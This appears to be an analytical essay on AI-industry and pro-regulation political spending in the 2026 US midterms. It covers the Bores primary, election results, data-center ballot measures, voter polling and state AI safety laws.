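Campaign Legal Center counts over $180 million given by AI companies and their leaders to industry-affiliated political groups. The total combines money from Anthropic with money from Andreessen and Brockman, so it shows how much the industry cares about elections but not which camp is ahead.

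The narrower count better measures spending intended to change AI policy, and the groups favoring regulation lead on that count. The party donations are better evidence of who can get a meeting at the White House.

### Who outspent whom in the Bores primary

The most expensive fight between the networks was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future had made Alex Bores its first target because he wrote the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of frontier models. In every account that gives both sides' AI spending, his supporters spent more than his opponents, though Miller and colleagues write that Big Tech's money "buried" him.

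| Account | Against Bores | For Bores |
|---|---|---|
| NDTV Profit | $8 million | $15 million |
| Stan | over $8.1 million | about $15 million |
| HR NEWS | $8.2 million | $13.2 million |
| UA.News, from CNBC | $8.3 million | about $15 million |
| Ynet | $8 million | $19 million |

The accounts agree closely on the money against Bores but differ on the money for him, probably because they include different groups. HR NEWS (2026) counts only the Public First network, and its two figures add up to almost exactly the $21.3 million that Sledge gives for both networks. Ynet (2026), an Israeli news site, counts supporters of regulation in general, which may include allies such as Dream NYC, a group with donors at Anthropic and OpenAI. By these figures, AI money for Bores was 1.6 to 2.4 times the AI money against him.

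The table leaves out a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor, which spent $10 million promoting the winner, Micah Lasher. Adding Leading the Future's $8.2 million brings the outside spending on the side opposing Bores to about $18 million, roughly equal to the highest figure for his side. Most of that $18 million didn't come from the AI industry.

With 85% of the vote counted, Lasher had 39.1% and Bores 35%. Lasher also had the support of the governor and the retiring congressman, so he might well have won without Leading the Future's help. He had campaigned on AI safety too, so accelerationists gained little from his victory. Some observers thought the attack ads helped Bores by letting him run as an enemy of the AI industry. The $25 million that Brockman then withheld was about three times what the network had spent against Bores.

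### Who won in November

NDTV Profit counts 41 winners out of 48 for Leading the Future and 10 out of 17 for Public First, which makes the industry look far more successful. The general-election candidates Gage names do not show the same pattern.

| Group | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Moskowitz, plus safe seats | Graham, Flint, Buckhout |
| Public First's Democrats | Rutinel, Poindexter, Brooks, Wiener | None |
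| Public First's Republicans | Ricketts | De La Cruz, Marques, Singer, Mealer |
| Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-AI group backing Republicans | None | Collins, Rogers, Hinson |
| Candidates Tomorrow Together opposed | None | Husted, Marshall, Ciscomani, Barrett, Van Orden, Bresnahan |
| Candidates Guardrails opposed | None | Husted, Flint, Feely, Buckhout, Gomez |

The populists beat ten different people, but their record is 11 out of 11 because both groups opposed Jon Husted of Ohio and he is counted twice. Aaron Flint and Laurie Buckhout also appear twice in the table, as losses for Leading the Future and successes for Guardrails.

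Party explains the results much better than AI money does. Democrats gained at least 45 seats in the House and nine in the Senate. Among the 24 different candidates in the table, every Democrat won and every Republican lost, except for Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat who lost in Los Angeles, and Pete Ricketts, a Republican who won in Nebraska.

The networks backed opposing candidates in Florida's 25th district, which allows a direct comparison. Public First's Republican committee spent about $1.6 million in the primaries to help Scott Singer, partly by attacking one of his rivals. Leading the Future spent $310,000 on the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz. Moskowitz won, although the network backing him spent only a fifth as much.

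Gomez's defeat is better evidence for the populists, since a national swing to the Democrats can't explain why a Democratic incumbent lost in a safe Democratic seat. Guardrails spent more than $1 million against Gomez and Flint, and another $300,000 supporting Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who beat Gomez. But his defeat is only one race, and incumbents can lose for many reasons. Curi reports that some Democrats object to Guardrails opposing members of their party, because it could help elect Republicans less inclined to regulate AI.

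### How the groups chose their races

A political group can get an impressive record by backing candidates who are already likely to win. If it backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning, it should expect 38 to win even if its ads don't persuade anyone.

Leading the Future often chose favorable races. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* points out that two of its Texas candidates won their primaries outright, in races that "were never close", after the network had spent about $1.26 million on them. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The populists also chose favorable races. Most of the candidates they opposed were Republicans running in a very bad year for Republicans.

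Graham's loss is the hardest for accelerationists to dismiss, because Trump had won South Carolina by 18 points in 2024. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". But the industry's groups sent their $4.8 million in the last weeks, when she already seemed to be in trouble. She had also held the seat only since July, when she succeeded her late brother, Lindsey Graham. The money failed to save her, but that doesn't show it caused her defeat.

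Many of the ads weren't about AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad from Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised Ben McAdams of Utah for having "fought back against MAGA". Another promoted Chris Gober, a Texas Republican whom the network's other arm supported, as a "MAGA warrior", and neither ad included anything about the candidate's views on AI.

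Counting winning candidates as gains for the accelerationists can also mislead, because winners don't always do what their backers want. McAdams now says he wants "federal guardrails" to make sure that AI develops carefully. Leading the Future spent over $2 million to help Byron Donalds become governor of Florida, and he came out in favor of state AI rules that its funders oppose.

### Data centers on the ballot

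Local votes on data centers avoid some of these problems, because voters decided on the buildings themselves. Gage counts 41 measures across ten states, and all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota, went against the industry. NDTV Profit reports 43 cities voting for restrictions, so the two sources differ on the number but agree on the direction.

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes heavy regulation of AI, objects that the total makes the result look more national than it was. Twenty-one of the successful measures were in Ohio. Some banned data centers or suspended construction, while others only required official approval or changed zoning rules. Measures also tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organized, so 40 out of 41 doesn't mean 98% of American towns would vote the same way.

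Many residents worry mainly about electricity bills and noise, so a vote against a data center isn't necessarily a vote against AI. In CNBC's poll, 63% said they would oppose an AI data center within ten miles, but they could be objecting to AI or to the local effects. Companies can also build elsewhere. Cato mentions Google's $15 billion expansion in Malaysia and warns that American towns may lose the economic benefits.

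Politicians have noticed the opposition, whatever its motives. Ynet reports that no Democratic campaign ads mentioned data centers between 2020 and 2024, but that 659 did in this election.

### What voters want and what they vote on

Most voters seem to want AI to slow down. CNBC found that 52% of registered voters thought companies should pause developing advanced AI until Congress passes AI rules, while 32% wanted development to continue. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. A CNN poll from September, cited in Financial Express' *Why Pro-AI groups poured $29 Million into US midterms* (2026), found that more than 75% of Americans had fears or concerns about AI's growth.

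These answers don't measure how much voters care. In an October New York Times/Siena poll, fewer than 1% of voters named AI and data centers as the most important issue in their vote for Congress. In a Gallup poll, voters ranked the subject tenth out of 11, ahead of only climate change. But in NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote.

Both results can be true because a voter can name only one most important issue but can call many issues major factors. Cato also notes that AI came last in several of NBC's exit polls, behind issues such as corruption and the cost of living, so 56% is low compared with the other issues. In October, almost nobody put AI first, even after an apparent rise in public attention. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research suggesting that attention to AI rose more in one week of September, after Jacob Coxon's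 resignation from Anthropic, than in the whole previous year.

The Blaze concludes from such numbers that tech won the midterms. It cites Adam Kovacevich, a Democrat who worked on Google's public policy team and later founded a technology advocacy group. He found that Democrats running for governor did better if they didn't support data-center bans. He also says nearly all the Democrats he considers "pro-innovation" have won. The Blaze adds that a Democratic Congress wouldn't threaten the industry's importance, because left-wing leaders want to control technology rather than get rid of it.

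The comparison between governors is suggestive, but candidates who support bans may run in different kinds of states from those who don't. Democrats also won almost everywhere that year, so pro-innovation Democrats would have won too. This national swing makes the populists' record hard to interpret as well. The Blaze is more convincing when it says that the elections weren't a referendum on technology, but if that's right, it's hard to see how the results could be a win for technology.

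Voters' weak interest may still be enough to affect Congress. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Joe Biden, told NDTV Profit that members will fear being on the wrong side of voters more than they fear pro-AI spending. He works for a progressive advocacy group and presumably wants this to be true, but candidates who expect the issue to grow have a reason to act early. The polls suggest that a politician could support a slowdown without much risk, but they are weaker evidence that voters will punish one who doesn't.

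### What has become law

In May 2025 the industry's allies in Congress tried to use a budget bill to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 that July, Ynet reports. This was a clear defeat for accelerationists, but the margin exaggerates the opposition. Even Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted to remove it after a compromise failed. Many opponents wanted to protect children or states' rights and had no particular view on how fast AI should develop.

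Trump and congressional leaders were pushing for a similar ban again by June 2026, according to Radio Free's *New Website Tracks AI Dark Money Campaign Spending* (2026). In the meantime, California and New York passed laws that require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Cato counts more than 1,000 AI bills in the last two state legislative sessions. That count is a poor measure of which camp is ahead, because it includes bills on every AI subject and many bills never become law.

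Neither state's law limits how quickly a company may train a more capable model, so the laws give decelerationists little of what they ask for. They are a success for people who want oversight, and they matter to accelerationists who want a single national rulebook.

The White House accord of September 29, 2026, requires even less. Trump signed it with the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. No court can enforce it, and it doesn't restrict the pace of development, so an accelerationist could sign it without changing any plans.

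When Congress does nothing, companies can keep developing AI as fast as they like. Accelerationists therefore need a new law only to override the states, while decelerationists need one for almost everything they want. Democrats will control both chambers in January, but a bill normally needs 60 votes to get through the Senate. Democrats had 47 seats before the election, including two independents, so a gain of nine brings them to 56. Even if all of them supported a cap on frontier training, they would need four Republicans to pass it, and overriding a veto would take 67 senators and two-thirds of the House.
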